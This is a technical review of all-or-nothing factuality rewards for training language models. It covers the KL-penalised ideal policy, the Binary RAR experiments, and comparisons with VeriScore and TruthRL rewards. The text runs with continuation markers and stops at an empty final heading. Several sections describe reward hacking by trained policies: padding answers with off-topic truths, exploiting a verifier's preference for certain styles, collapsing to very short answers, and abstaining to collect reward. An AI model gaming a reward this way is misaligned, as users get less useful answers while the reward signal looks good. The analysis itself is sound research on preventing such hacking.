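This is not direct evidence against a reward with only a few levels, because a sum over 30 criteria can take many values. Late in medical training, the policy satisfied about 98% of the weighted criteria, so scores within a group often differed very little. If 15 of 16 answers each miss one criterion of equal weight and the last misses none, GRPO gives the last answer an advantage of +3.9. Rounding the total might remove this signal, but Yang, Guo and colleagues did not test rounding.

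One remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is removed. With half the criteria removed, the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical benchmark and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science one. Removing similar criteria together improved results further, since a near-duplicate could otherwise keep rewarding the same trick.

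The improvement came mostly from a slower decline. On the science benchmark, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with none removed. Almost every result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

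## What should an all-or-nothing factuality reward do in theory?

In their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Chen, Asai and colleagues claim to show theoretically that Binary RAR, their all-or-nothing reward, makes answers with errors less likely while preserving the distribution of error-free answers. Their summary for general readers adds that models cannot cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers. The theoretical result follows from the KL-penalised objective in a few lines, but the claim about shorter answers does not follow from it. Short answers contain errors less often, so making answers with errors less likely also makes answers shorter on average.

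### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the KL-penalised objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the earlier formula for the ideal policy. In full, it reads:

p(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log p(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z. Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

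KL(π ‖ p) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E[r(y)]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ p)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. J therefore reaches its maximum only when π equals p. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by setting the derivative of the objective to zero while keeping the total probability at 1.

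The last equation also ranks suboptimal policies. If the model cannot represent p exactly, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ p).

### Error-free answers keep their relative odds

With a binary reward, exp(r(y)/β) has only two possible values. It is exp(1/β) for every error-free answer, meaning one that passes the check, and 1 for every other answer. If the starting model writes an error-free answer with probability A, the ideal policy does so with probability

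A · exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A · exp(1/β))

For example, if A is 20% and β is 0.5, the pass rate rises to 65%. The probability of every error-free answer rises by the same factor, so if the starting model writes one of them twice as often as another, the ideal policy does too. Answers with errors also keep their relative odds, however many errors each contains.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the KL penalty into three parts, which penalize changes to the pass rate, the mix of correct answers, and the mix of incorrect answers. Only a change in the pass rate earns any reward, so the ideal policy changes the pass rate and leaves both mixes alone.

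As β approaches zero, the ideal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the *filtered model*, which is the starting model's distribution with the failing answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. One could sample from it without training by having the starting model write answers until one passes. Error-free answers would keep their tone, format and level of detail, which is the theoretical reason to expect Binary RAR to preserve other skills.

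The same β has different effects on different prompts. Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90% pass rate requires a β of 0.23 if the starting model passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it passes half the time. If the starting model already passes 90% of the time, no change is needed.

### How a continuous reward differs

A continuous reward multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(difference in reward / β), even when neither contains an error. The table applies this to the four answers about Marta Heller, with β at 0.1 and invented probabilities for the starting model. We assume the retrieved documents contradict at least one error in the full biography and nothing in the other three answers.

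| Answer | Starting model | Ideal policy, binary reward | Ideal policy, F/(T+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full biography, mostly wrong | 80% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| Five relevant facts | 12% | 60% | 37% |
| Five relevant facts and 15 filler claims | 6% | 30% | 61% |
| One fact | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |

The binary reward gives the three passing answers the same score, so the relevant answer stays twice as common as the padded one. Under F/(T+1), the padded answer goes from half as common as the relevant one to 1.6 times as common. A weaker KL penalty would make this worse, because the ideal policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers as β approaches zero (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026), and here only the padded answer has the highest reward. But F/(T+1) almost eliminates the one-fact answer, while the binary reward makes it five times as common as before.

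With a perfect verifier, plain precision, F/T, would also give all three answers a reward of 1 and leave their odds unchanged. The two rewards differ on answers that contain errors. An answer with nine supported claims and one false one has a precision of 0.90, and adding ten supported filler claims raises it to 0.95. With β at 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the padded version against the original by 1.6. Under the binary reward, both versions earn 0, provided the verifier catches the false claim. In practice, VeriScore also marks inconclusive claims as unsupported, so some error-free answers also differ in precision.

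The binary reward slightly discourages padding. If an answer has a 60% chance of passing, adding a general truth with a 99% chance of being accepted lowers the answer's chance to about 59.4%. If the reward were precision instead, and the answer scored 0.60, the same claim would raise the expected score. Adding a claim can never raise a binary reward and removing one can never lower it, so the reward favors saying less.

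### Why answers still get shorter

A made-up example, not taken from any of the papers, shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. An answer with five claims is then error-free 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and an answer with 30 claims only 4.2% of the time (0.9³⁰). If the starting model writes equal numbers of five-claim and 30-claim answers, about 93% of the answers that pass are short. The average length is 17.5 claims across all answers but 6.7 among those that pass.

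Filtering preserves the distribution of error-free answers, as the ICML abstract claims. The odds between a particular 30-claim answer and a particular five-claim answer, both without errors, stay the same. But fewer long answers remain, so users would still see much shorter answers than before.

The effect depends heavily on how reliable the claims are:

| Chance that each claim passes | 5-claim answers that pass | 30-claim answers that pass | Short answers among those that pass | Average claims after filtering |
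|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.1% | 99.6% | 5.1 |
| 90% | 59% | 4.2% | 93% | 6.7 |
| 95% | 77% | 21% | 78% | 10.4 |
| 99% | 95% | 74% | 56% | 15.9 |

Answers about obscure subjects should therefore shrink much more than answers about familiar ones. Binary RAR penalises only contradictions, so the pressure to shorten answers is weaker than you would expect from the accuracy of the claims. If the documents contradict 3% of claims, slightly more than Song and colleagues found, 40% of the 30-claim answers would pass, and short answers would make up 68% of those that pass.

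Assuming that errors are independent is also a strong assumption, because they often occur together, for instance when a model confuses two people with the same name. In the extreme case, where each answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, long and short answers pass equally often and filtering doesn't change the average length.

A factuality reward is supposed to shorten answers somewhat. Suppose an answer has 20 claims that are each 99% likely to be right and 10 that are each 70% likely. The whole answer is error-free only 2.3% of the time, but without the 10 doubtful claims it is error-free 82% of the time. If the starting model writes both versions equally often, the shorter one makes up 97% of the answers that earn the reward. The user loses 10 claims, of which three are false on average.

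The reward does not distinguish between dropping only unreliable claims and dropping reliable ones as well. An abstention contains no claims, so it always passes. If a starting model abstains 1% of the time and otherwise writes the 30-claim answers from the first example, keeping only the answers that pass raises the abstention rate to 19%.

### What happens without a KL penalty

The ideal policy keeps the starting model's odds only because of the KL penalty. If β is zero, J is the pass rate, and every policy that never makes an error gets the maximum score of 1. A policy that always writes "Marta Heller was a chemist" then ties with one that keeps every error-free answer in its original proportion. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues therefore call the penalty a prerequisite for optimal policies that do not degenerate (*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, 2026).

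Training favours the tied policies that concentrate on already common answers. While some answers still fail, each update strengthens an error-free answer in proportion to how often the policy writes it, so common answers become more likely relative to rare ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this loss of variety to maximising expected reward, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure and needs careful tuning.

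A strong penalty can also prevent learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested several values of β on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. At β = 0.3, the model kept a wide variety of solutions on the PantryPlan tasks, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded 82.5% of the time. On the MathIR tasks, the same β reduced that success rate to 20.7%, while a method that replays earlier correct solutions reached 81.6%. A low starting pass rate might explain the difference. At β = 0.3, exp(1/β) is only 28, so even the ideal policy could raise a 1% pass rate to at most 22%.

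### When the model cannot represent the ideal policy

Lowering β raises the ideal pass rate, but it also changes which imperfect policy is best. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, of which only the first three are valid. The starting model produces the five with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The filtered distribution drops the last two and doubles the probabilities of the others to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

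Dymetman compares it with three other policies. The first always writes output 1. The second is a near-copy of the filtered distribution that puts 7% of its probability on the invalid outputs. The third usually writes output 3 but is valid more often than the near-copy. The table gives J for each.

| Policy | Probabilities of outputs 1 to 5 | Pass rate | KL from starting model | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 0.01 |
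|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered distribution | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Near-copy | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Mostly output 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| Output 1 only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

The filtered distribution has the highest J at both settings. If the model cannot represent it, the near-copy is best at β = 0.1. When β is below about 0.064, the policy that mostly writes output 3 has a higher J than the near-copy, because its five-point advantage in pass rate outweighs its larger KL penalty. At β = 0.01, the best of the three is the policy that always writes output 1, even though output 1 was the starting model's rarest valid output.

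Dymetman argues that this choice arises for real language models. A model can learn to repeat one valid output by making each of its tokens likely in turn, but to match the filtered distribution, it has to get the probabilities right at every point where valid answers diverge. With a small β, training should therefore favour policies that concentrate on a few outputs. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

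He tests it on a model small enough for exact calculation. The model writes sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are valid, and the starting model writes one of them about 35% of the time. But the trained policy's choice of third token depends only on the second, so it cannot use the first token to choose a match. At β = 0.2, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which are the sequences it can produce by copying the previous token. The filtered distribution gives the other six valid sequences about 49% of its probability. At β = 0.1, the trained policy writes 000 97% of the time.

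Removing the restriction did not fully solve the problem. A policy that could see both earlier tokens could represent the filtered distribution, but it still collapsed at small β when training began from the starting model. The early updates raised the pass rate so quickly that the policy settled on a few sequences before it got near the ideal. Starting from a policy trained with a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially.

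### When the model does not know which claims are false

A large language model can use all the preceding text, so it does not share the toy model's restriction. In factuality training, the obstacle is missing knowledge. Suppose Marta Heller was born in 1931, and the starting model gives her birth year as 1931 in 40% of its answers and as 1932 in the rest. If the documents contradict 1932, the filtered distribution contains only 1931. Training on this prompt could teach the policy her birth year, but not those of people who never appear in the training data. For them, the policy can only apply general habits, such as leaving out dates, making fewer claims or expressing uncertainty.

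In the earlier example with answers of five and 30 claims, suppose the policy cannot tell true claims from false ones and can choose only the length of its answer. Short answers receive an average reward of 0.59 and long ones 0.042, so the best policy multiplies the odds of a short answer by exp(0.548/β). At β = 0.1, it writes short answers 99.6% of the time, compared with 93% for the ideal, filtered distribution, and it still passes only 59% of the time. As β approaches zero, long answers disappear, whereas they make up about 7% of the filtered distribution.

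The formula for the ideal policy raises the probability of every error-free answer, however rare, but a real training run can reinforce only the ones it samples. If the policy writes four 30-claim answers to a prompt, all four fail 84% of the time, and GRPO then gets no training signal from that prompt. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case in which only 21 of 6,000 answers earned a pass-or-fail reward. Some of the failed answers had met about 90% of the weighted criteria.

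Real runs also stop well short of these limits. At β = 0.003, exp(1/β) is already a 145-digit number, so lowering β further hardly changes the ideal policy. Yet in the Binary RAR experiments, the policy wrote overly short answers at β = 0.001 but not at 0.003. This difference must come from how far each run moved from the starting model.

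## What happened when models were trained with an all-or-nothing reward?

When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Binary RAR, the hallucination rate fell by 39.3% in long answers and by 54.4% in short ones, while most scores on general benchmarks changed little. A VeriScore reward reduced hallucinations in long answers almost as much but made the model noticeably less helpful. But an all-or-nothing reward was not enough by itself. Another two-valued reward still made the answers worse, and Binary RAR produced very short answers when the KL penalty was too weak.

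### One verdict per answer

The researchers took their training prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and had GPT-4.1 select those that call for checkable facts. They searched Google for each prompt in advance, stored up to ten relevant web pages, and dropped prompts with fewer than three reliable pages. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had also used a language model to pick factual questions from WildChat, but so many poor prompts got through that they switched to synthetic ones. Requiring three reliable pages may have removed some of the poor prompts in this study.

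Scoring an answer takes three steps:

1. BM25, a search method based on matching keywords, picks the eight most relevant passages from the stored pages. Each passage has up to 512 tokens.
2. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, receives the prompt, the answer and the eight passages, which is at most about 4,100 tokens of evidence.
3. The verifier writes a brief explanation and gives a score of 0 or 1.

The verifier is instructed to give a 0 only for a clear contradiction, such as a wrong date, name, quantity, cause or attribution, and to specify the contradiction in its explanation. It does not count omissions as errors, or statements that the passages neither support nor contradict.

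Each training step uses eight answers to each of 16 prompts, so a run of 2,000 steps needs 256,000 verdicts, one per answer. If every answer had 25 claims, checking them one by one would take 6.4 million verdicts, plus the work of extracting the claims. The reported speedup is much smaller, a factor of two to four, probably because the verifier must read a whole answer and all eight passages for each verdict.

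### Fewer hallucinations

The researchers compared Binary RAR with four other ways of training the same models. The two offline methods were supervised fine-tuning on answers with a high VeriScore and DPO on pairs chosen for factuality. Of the two online methods, one used a reward from an LLM judge and the other used a reward from VeriScore. The researchers did not try offline training on binary verdicts, because collecting suitable data would have been inefficient.

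The long-answer tests used biographies and WildHallucinations, a set of questions about real people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. For these tests, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that a FActScore check did not support. The short-answer tests used PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The table shows one average for the two long-answer sets and another for the two short-answer sets.

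| Training | Long answers, Qwen3-8B | Short answers, Qwen3-8B | Long answers, Qwen3-4B | Short answers, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 63.8% | 69.2% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 58.7% | 68.5% |
| Online, LLM judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 62.2% |
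| Online, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 37.7% | 41.9% |

Binary RAR had the lowest rate in every column, but for long answers from Qwen3-8B it was only 3.1 points below VeriScore. Nearly all of that gap came from the biographies, where Binary RAR's rate was 45.8% and VeriScore's was 51.7%. On WildHallucinations, the rates were almost equal, at 29.2% and 29.5%. For Qwen3-4B, the gap in long answers was 9.2 points, and Binary RAR did better on both sets.

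If anything, the long-answer test favoured the policy trained with the VeriScore reward, because the test and the reward used the same prompts to extract and verify claims. The policy trained with Binary RAR did better even though its reward was less similar to the test.

The judge reward made long answers less accurate in both models. DPO helped, but much less than online training with VeriScore. The researchers attribute DPO's smaller gain to its training data, which contain errors even in the preferred answers and do not change as the model improves.

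Abstention accounts for most of the improvement on short questions. After training with Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. On PopQA, incorrect answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. Among the PopQA questions that the model attempted, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after it, so the model could answer about as many questions correctly as before but was better at abstaining on those it could not.

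### Which skills survived

Ten benchmarks measured side effects. Two of them, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, test how models answer open-ended requests; AlpacaEval's scores were corrected for length and Arena-Hard's for style. A third, IFEval, uses fixed rules to check whether a model follows instructions, such as using a required format. The other seven cover factual and scientific questions, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

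| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | IFEval | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.7 | 18.7 | 87.2 | 65.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.7 | 17.4 | 86.9 | 64.6 |
| DPO | 53.0 | 18.3 | 84.5 | 65.1 |
| Online, LLM judge | 55.0 | 18.0 | 82.2 | 64.3 |
| Online, VeriScore | 42.2 | 14.9 | 88.7 | 64.3 |
| Online, Binary RAR | 53.9 | 17.9 | 85.2 | 66.5 |

The difference was clearest on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore policy lost 12.5 points and the Binary RAR policy lost 0.8. Binary RAR also shortened the answers there, but the win rate without the length correction barely changed, from 59.4% before training to 59.3% after, so the correction did not hide a loss. The contrast was weaker on Qwen3-4B, where the AlpacaEval score fell from 41.7 to 38.4 with VeriScore and rose to 43.0 with Binary RAR.

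Chen, Asai and colleagues say in their ICML abstract that Binary RAR preserves instruction following, mathematics and coding better than continuous rewards do. The benchmarks only partly support this. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the VeriScore policy gained 1.5 points while the Binary RAR policy lost 2. With Qwen3-4B, the VeriScore policy again scored slightly higher on IFEval, 86.0 against 84.7.

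In mathematics and coding, Binary RAR scored slightly higher on Qwen3-8B. The largest difference in mathematics was 3.3 points on Minerva, or nine of its 272 problems. On Qwen3-4B, the average of the seven other tests fell from 63.8 to 62.8 with VeriScore and to 63.1 with Binary RAR, so neither reward had a real advantage. The researchers suggest that every method preserved these skills because the training prompts had little to do with them. The evidence that Binary RAR has milder side effects therefore comes mainly from answers to open-ended requests.

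The judge reward improved helpfulness surprisingly little, given that a judge scores roughly that quality. It raised AlpacaEval scores by 0.3 points for the larger model and 0.6 for the smaller one, while IFEval scores fell by 5.0 and 11.8 points, respectively.

### What disappeared from the answers

Training with an all-or-nothing reward shortened answers, as the previous calculations predicted. In Qwen3-8B's biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6 per biography, while unsupported claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0.

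A policy that could not distinguish its reliable claims from its unreliable ones would have cut both in proportion, leaving about four correct claims when it shortened the original biographies to 13.6 claims. Qwen3-8B kept more than twice as many correct claims, so it must have been fairly good at identifying doubtful ones. This is better than the worst case described earlier, in which the policy can only control the length of its answers.

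Although the number of correct claims did not change, users may not get the same information, because a biography can lose a specific fact and gain a trivial one. The average may also combine very different answers, since the trained model sometimes wrote that it was unsure about a person or a detail. Over a third of the remaining claims were unsupported, so the model was far from the error-free answers it would write in theory. Some of those claims may be true or merely unconfirmed, and Binary RAR does not penalise such claims.

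The researchers' examples suggest that detail survived in at least some answers. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave false information about Connecticut and Rhode Island in an answer about American states named after royalty. After training with Binary RAR, it left out those errors and added more states that belong on the list. In another example, the Binary RAR policy gave well-structured guidance with many specifics, while the VeriScore policy answered the same request in general terms. The researchers say answers like the VeriScore policy's come from adding true but off-topic statements and replacing details with safe, high-level ones. They chose these examples to illustrate their argument, so the examples don't show how often such differences occur.

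A third example explains why the judge reward failed to improve accuracy. The researchers scored two answers to the same request, one with a factual error and one without. The judge, VeriScore and Binary RAR all gave the flawed answer the lower score. But correcting the error raised the judge's score for that answer by only 0.1, because the judge put more weight on how elaborate the answer was. A policy trained on the judge's scores can therefore gain more by elaborating than by getting a fact right. With Binary RAR, correcting the only error raises the reward from 0 to 1.

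### Two values were not enough

Binary RAR differs from VeriScore mainly in giving only two possible rewards and in judging the whole answer at once instead of counting claims. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers trained policies with three other rewards.

| | Counts claims | Judges the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Many values** | VeriScore: generic and off-topic truths. Share of claims not contradicted: less relevant truths | Rating from 0 to 10: exploited the verifier's taste in style |
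| **Two values** | VeriScore with a threshold at 0.5: still sensitive to style, less helpful answers | Binary RAR: helpfulness preserved |

The failure of the thresholded VeriScore shows most clearly that a coarse reward does not by itself protect a policy from reward hacking. An answer earned 1 if at least about half its claims were supported and 0 otherwise, so the reward was as coarse as Binary RAR's. The researchers report that the reward was still sensitive to the style of the answer and that the policy became less helpful.

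The example of Marta Heller shows one likely reason. Her full biography has nine supported claims out of 30, a precision of 0.30, and gets a reward of 0. If the policy adds 13 general truths about chemistry, the precision rises to 22/43, or 0.51, and the reward rises to 1, even though all 21 unsupported claims remain. Correcting them after the answer has passed the threshold doesn't increase the reward. Under Binary RAR, the same padding wouldn't raise the reward, because the contradictions would still be in the answer. Such padding would have helped Qwen3-8B get the all-or-nothing reward, since its long answers had an average precision of only 38% on the test sets before training.

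The second variant kept the continuous score but counted a claim against the answer only if the evidence contradicted it. This was meant to remove errors caused by inconclusive searches. If a search returns nothing relevant, for example, every answer gets the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the mistake. But the policy began making true statements that were less relevant to the question, and its AlpacaEval score dropped. Adding uncontradicted claims could still dilute the penalty for a contradicted one. Leniency toward inconclusive claims therefore cannot by itself explain why Binary RAR did better.

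The third variant kept Binary RAR's verifier, retrieved evidence and list of what counts as an error, but changed the scale. The verifier rated each answer from 0 to 10, where low numbers meant confidence that the answer contained an error and high numbers meant confidence that it did not. This is the cleanest test of a coarser score, and the binary score did better. The policy trained on ratings learned to exploit the verifier's preference for certain styles. A change of style that lifts an answer from 8 to 9 increases the reward on the finer scale, while the binary verdict is probably 1 in both cases.

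The researchers conclude that Binary RAR needs both to judge the whole answer and to give a binary reward. The experiments fit that conclusion, but Binary RAR's advantage may come more from its strict standard than from judging the answer as a whole. It allows no contradictions, while the binary VeriScore reward allows unsupported claims in up to half of the answer. A claim-by-claim check that gave 1 only when it found no contradicted claim would help separate these explanations. The researchers did not report that test, or one with a higher VeriScore threshold. They showed the variants' results only as points on a scatter plot, so it is hard to say how much worse each one was.

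### How strong the KL penalty has to be

Binary RAR can also be exploited. With β at 0.001, the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which lowered both the hallucination rate and the AlpacaEval win rate. With β at 0.003, it kept its answers informative and still hallucinated less. Wang, Yang and colleagues saw a similar collapse with their own all-or-nothing reward.

Models can therefore cheat the all-or-nothing reward by giving shorter answers, contrary to the researchers' summary for general readers. A suitable KL penalty prevented this, so the reward and the penalty have to be judged together.

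The researchers do not name the model that failed at 0.001, and they used the same value for the main run of Qwen3-8B. If Qwen3-8B was the model that failed, its main run should also have produced uninformative answers, but its AlpacaEval score was 53.9, close to where it began. The failure therefore more likely occurred with Qwen3-4B. If so, a penalty strong enough for one model can be too weak for another in the same family, and anyone who uses Binary RAR on a new model has to find the right value by trial and error.

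### Was VeriScore a fair opponent?

The VeriScore baseline in the Binary RAR study probably lacked the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had added to discourage filler. The study describes the baseline's reward as the percentage of supported claims. Its appendix contains prompts for extracting and verifying claims, but none for judging relevance, and it lists no weights for relevance or detail.

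If so, Binary RAR beat a version of VeriScore with a known weakness, and the general, off-topic answers in the examples are what one would expect from it. A relevance term might have prevented much of the damage, since the 12.5 points that Qwen3-8B lost on AlpacaEval are similar in size to the 11 points that the term added to the win rate for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, because the judges compared the answers with those of different models. The comparison shows that Binary RAR is better than rewarding precision alone, but not that it is better than the three-part reward.

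Later work gives reason for caution here, because the VeriScore baseline in *Only Say What You Know* had both the relevance and the detail term and scored within a point of Binary RAR on factuality for each of four models. The relevance term may also have had little influence on factuality. When Amatya and colleagues trained with the three-part reward for 400 steps, the term contributed about 0.03 to an average reward near 0.3, and long-form scores with and without it differed by less than two points. Neither result shows whether the relevance term would have kept the AlpacaEval score from falling.

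Abstentions also make the comparison on short questions uneven. Binary RAR gives full reward to an answer that admits uncertainty. Under F/(T+1), an answer without claims scores 0, the same as an answer whose only claim is false. If the baseline scored abstentions this way, its policy had no direct incentive to abstain, and much of the 14.7-point gap would come from how the two rewards score abstentions. A continuous reward could also give credit for abstentions, so this advantage does not require a binary reward.

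The researchers also stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 steps, when most runs lasted about 2,000, to prevent further losses on the benchmarks for general skills. This probably made VeriScore look better on those benchmarks than a full run would have, which strengthens the evidence that its reward was harmful. But stopping early may also have made VeriScore look less accurate. With VeriScore, the hallucination rate in Qwen3-8B's long answers was only 3.1 points higher than with Binary RAR after about half as many steps, and more training might have closed that gap while reducing helpfulness further. A plot of hallucination rate against helpfulness throughout training would show whether Binary RAR gives a lower hallucination rate at every level of helpfulness.

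Stopping early also weakens the benchmarks as evidence. Once researchers use a score to decide when to stop or how strong a penalty to set, a good result on it partly reflects that choice. For example, AlpacaEval exposed the failure at β = 0.001, but it is also the main evidence that Binary RAR keeps a model helpful. Arena-Hard offers some support, since Qwen3-8B lost only 0.8 points and Qwen3-4B 0.1, but it is a fully independent check only if the researchers did not also consult it while tuning.

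## How can an all-or-nothing reward still fail?

The best-documented way to exploit Binary RAR is to give very short answers when the KL penalty is weak, but the reward has other weaknesses. An abstention receives the same reward as a correct answer, and false statements are not penalized if the retrieved documents do not address them. A single mistake by the verifier can decide the whole score, and a nearly correct answer receives no reward. Researchers have observed some of these failures in training, mostly with related rewards or in other tasks. The rest are inferences from how the reward works.

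### When does answering pay?

Suppose a question has a short answer, and a reward gives c points for a correct answer, a for an abstention and w for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right earns p·c + (1 − p)·w on average if it answers, and a if it abstains. Answering therefore earns more when

p > (a − w) / (c − w)

Binary RAR gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer (c) or an abstention (a) and 0 for a wrong answer (w), so the confidence threshold for answering is 1. A model that is 99% sure has a higher expected reward if it abstains, and a model that is certain gets the same reward either way. Only the KL penalty pushes the policy to keep answering.

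Other rewards set lower thresholds. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 50%. The short-answer reward in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025) gives 1, 0.1 and 0 for the same three outcomes, which puts the threshold at 10%. It also gives −0.2 when the scoring program cannot extract an answer, so a badly formatted output scores less than a wrong one.

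A binary reward can encourage either guessing or abstaining, depending on how it scores abstentions. Wei and colleagues compare their reward with a binary baseline that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. Its threshold is 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Binary RAR also has two values, but it encourages abstaining because it gives abstentions the same reward as correct answers.

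The table shows the GRPO advantages when a policy responds to the same question eight times, with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers.

| Reward (correct, abstention, wrong) | Threshold | Advantage if correct | Advantage if abstaining | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR (1, 1, 0) | 100% | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| TruthRL (1, 0, −1) | 50% | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
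| December 2025 rule (1, 0.1, 0) | 10% | +2.63 | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| TruthRL's binary baseline (1, −1, −1) | 0% | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

The abstention gets a positive advantage when its reward is higher than the average reward of the other seven attempts. One of those seven (14%) is correct, which is above the December rule's threshold and below TruthRL's. The December rule therefore discourages abstaining on this question, while TruthRL encourages it, though less than it encourages the correct answer. Binary RAR reinforces the abstention and the correct answer equally.

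### How abstention responds to the reward

Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. With retrieved documents in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average hallucination rate of 54.1% before training, 47.7% after training with the binary baseline, and 18.8% after training with the three-level reward, which is 61% lower than with the binary baseline.

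The three-level reward also led to fewer correct answers than the baseline, 44.4% compared with 52.2%. The model abstained on about 37% of questions, while the baseline almost never abstained. Compared with the baseline, about four-fifths of these abstentions replaced wrong answers and one-fifth replaced correct ones, which is a good trade with a threshold of 50%. The model trained with the three-level reward also gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the starting model, which answered only 37.7% of questions correctly.

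Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining. The results are for CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary baseline) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rises with the threshold, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues did not test a reward of 1 for abstaining, which would match Binary RAR. They prefer a reward of 0 because it gives the best truthfulness score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer to users, a reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which an experiment cannot settle.

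### Can the KL penalty keep a model answering?

Suppose a model is 99% sure of an answer, cannot tell when it is wrong, and abstains only once in a thousand attempts. Under Binary RAR, abstaining earns 0.01 more on average than answering, so the ideal policy multiplies the odds of abstaining by exp(0.01/β). At β = 0.003, the factor is 28 and the abstention rate rises to 2.7%. At β = 0.001, the factor is about 22,000 and the policy abstains 96% of the time.

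Real training runs stop far short of the ideal policy, so these figures are not forecasts. Qwen3-8B, trained at β = 0.001, abstained on about half of the PopQA questions and kept most of its correct answers. Complete collapse into abstention under Binary RAR is therefore an inference. Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that the easiest way to raise the reward without changing the model much is to keep confident answers and abstain on the rest. This requires a capable starting model that already abstains occasionally and has some sense of what it knows. They also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, which would have caught some kinds of collapse.

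Models learn to abstain faster than they learn to answer correctly. In *Enhancing Reliability*, the hallucination rate of MiMo-7B, an open model from Xiaomi, fell steeply on TriviaQA during the first 40 training steps, while accuracy rose mainly afterwards. Abstention can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model recognised none of the unanswerable questions.

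Chen, Asai and colleagues included such an instruction in their short-answer tests, so their abstention rates may not carry over to ordinary conversations. However, the trained model also sometimes admitted uncertainty in biographies.

### What the documents leave out

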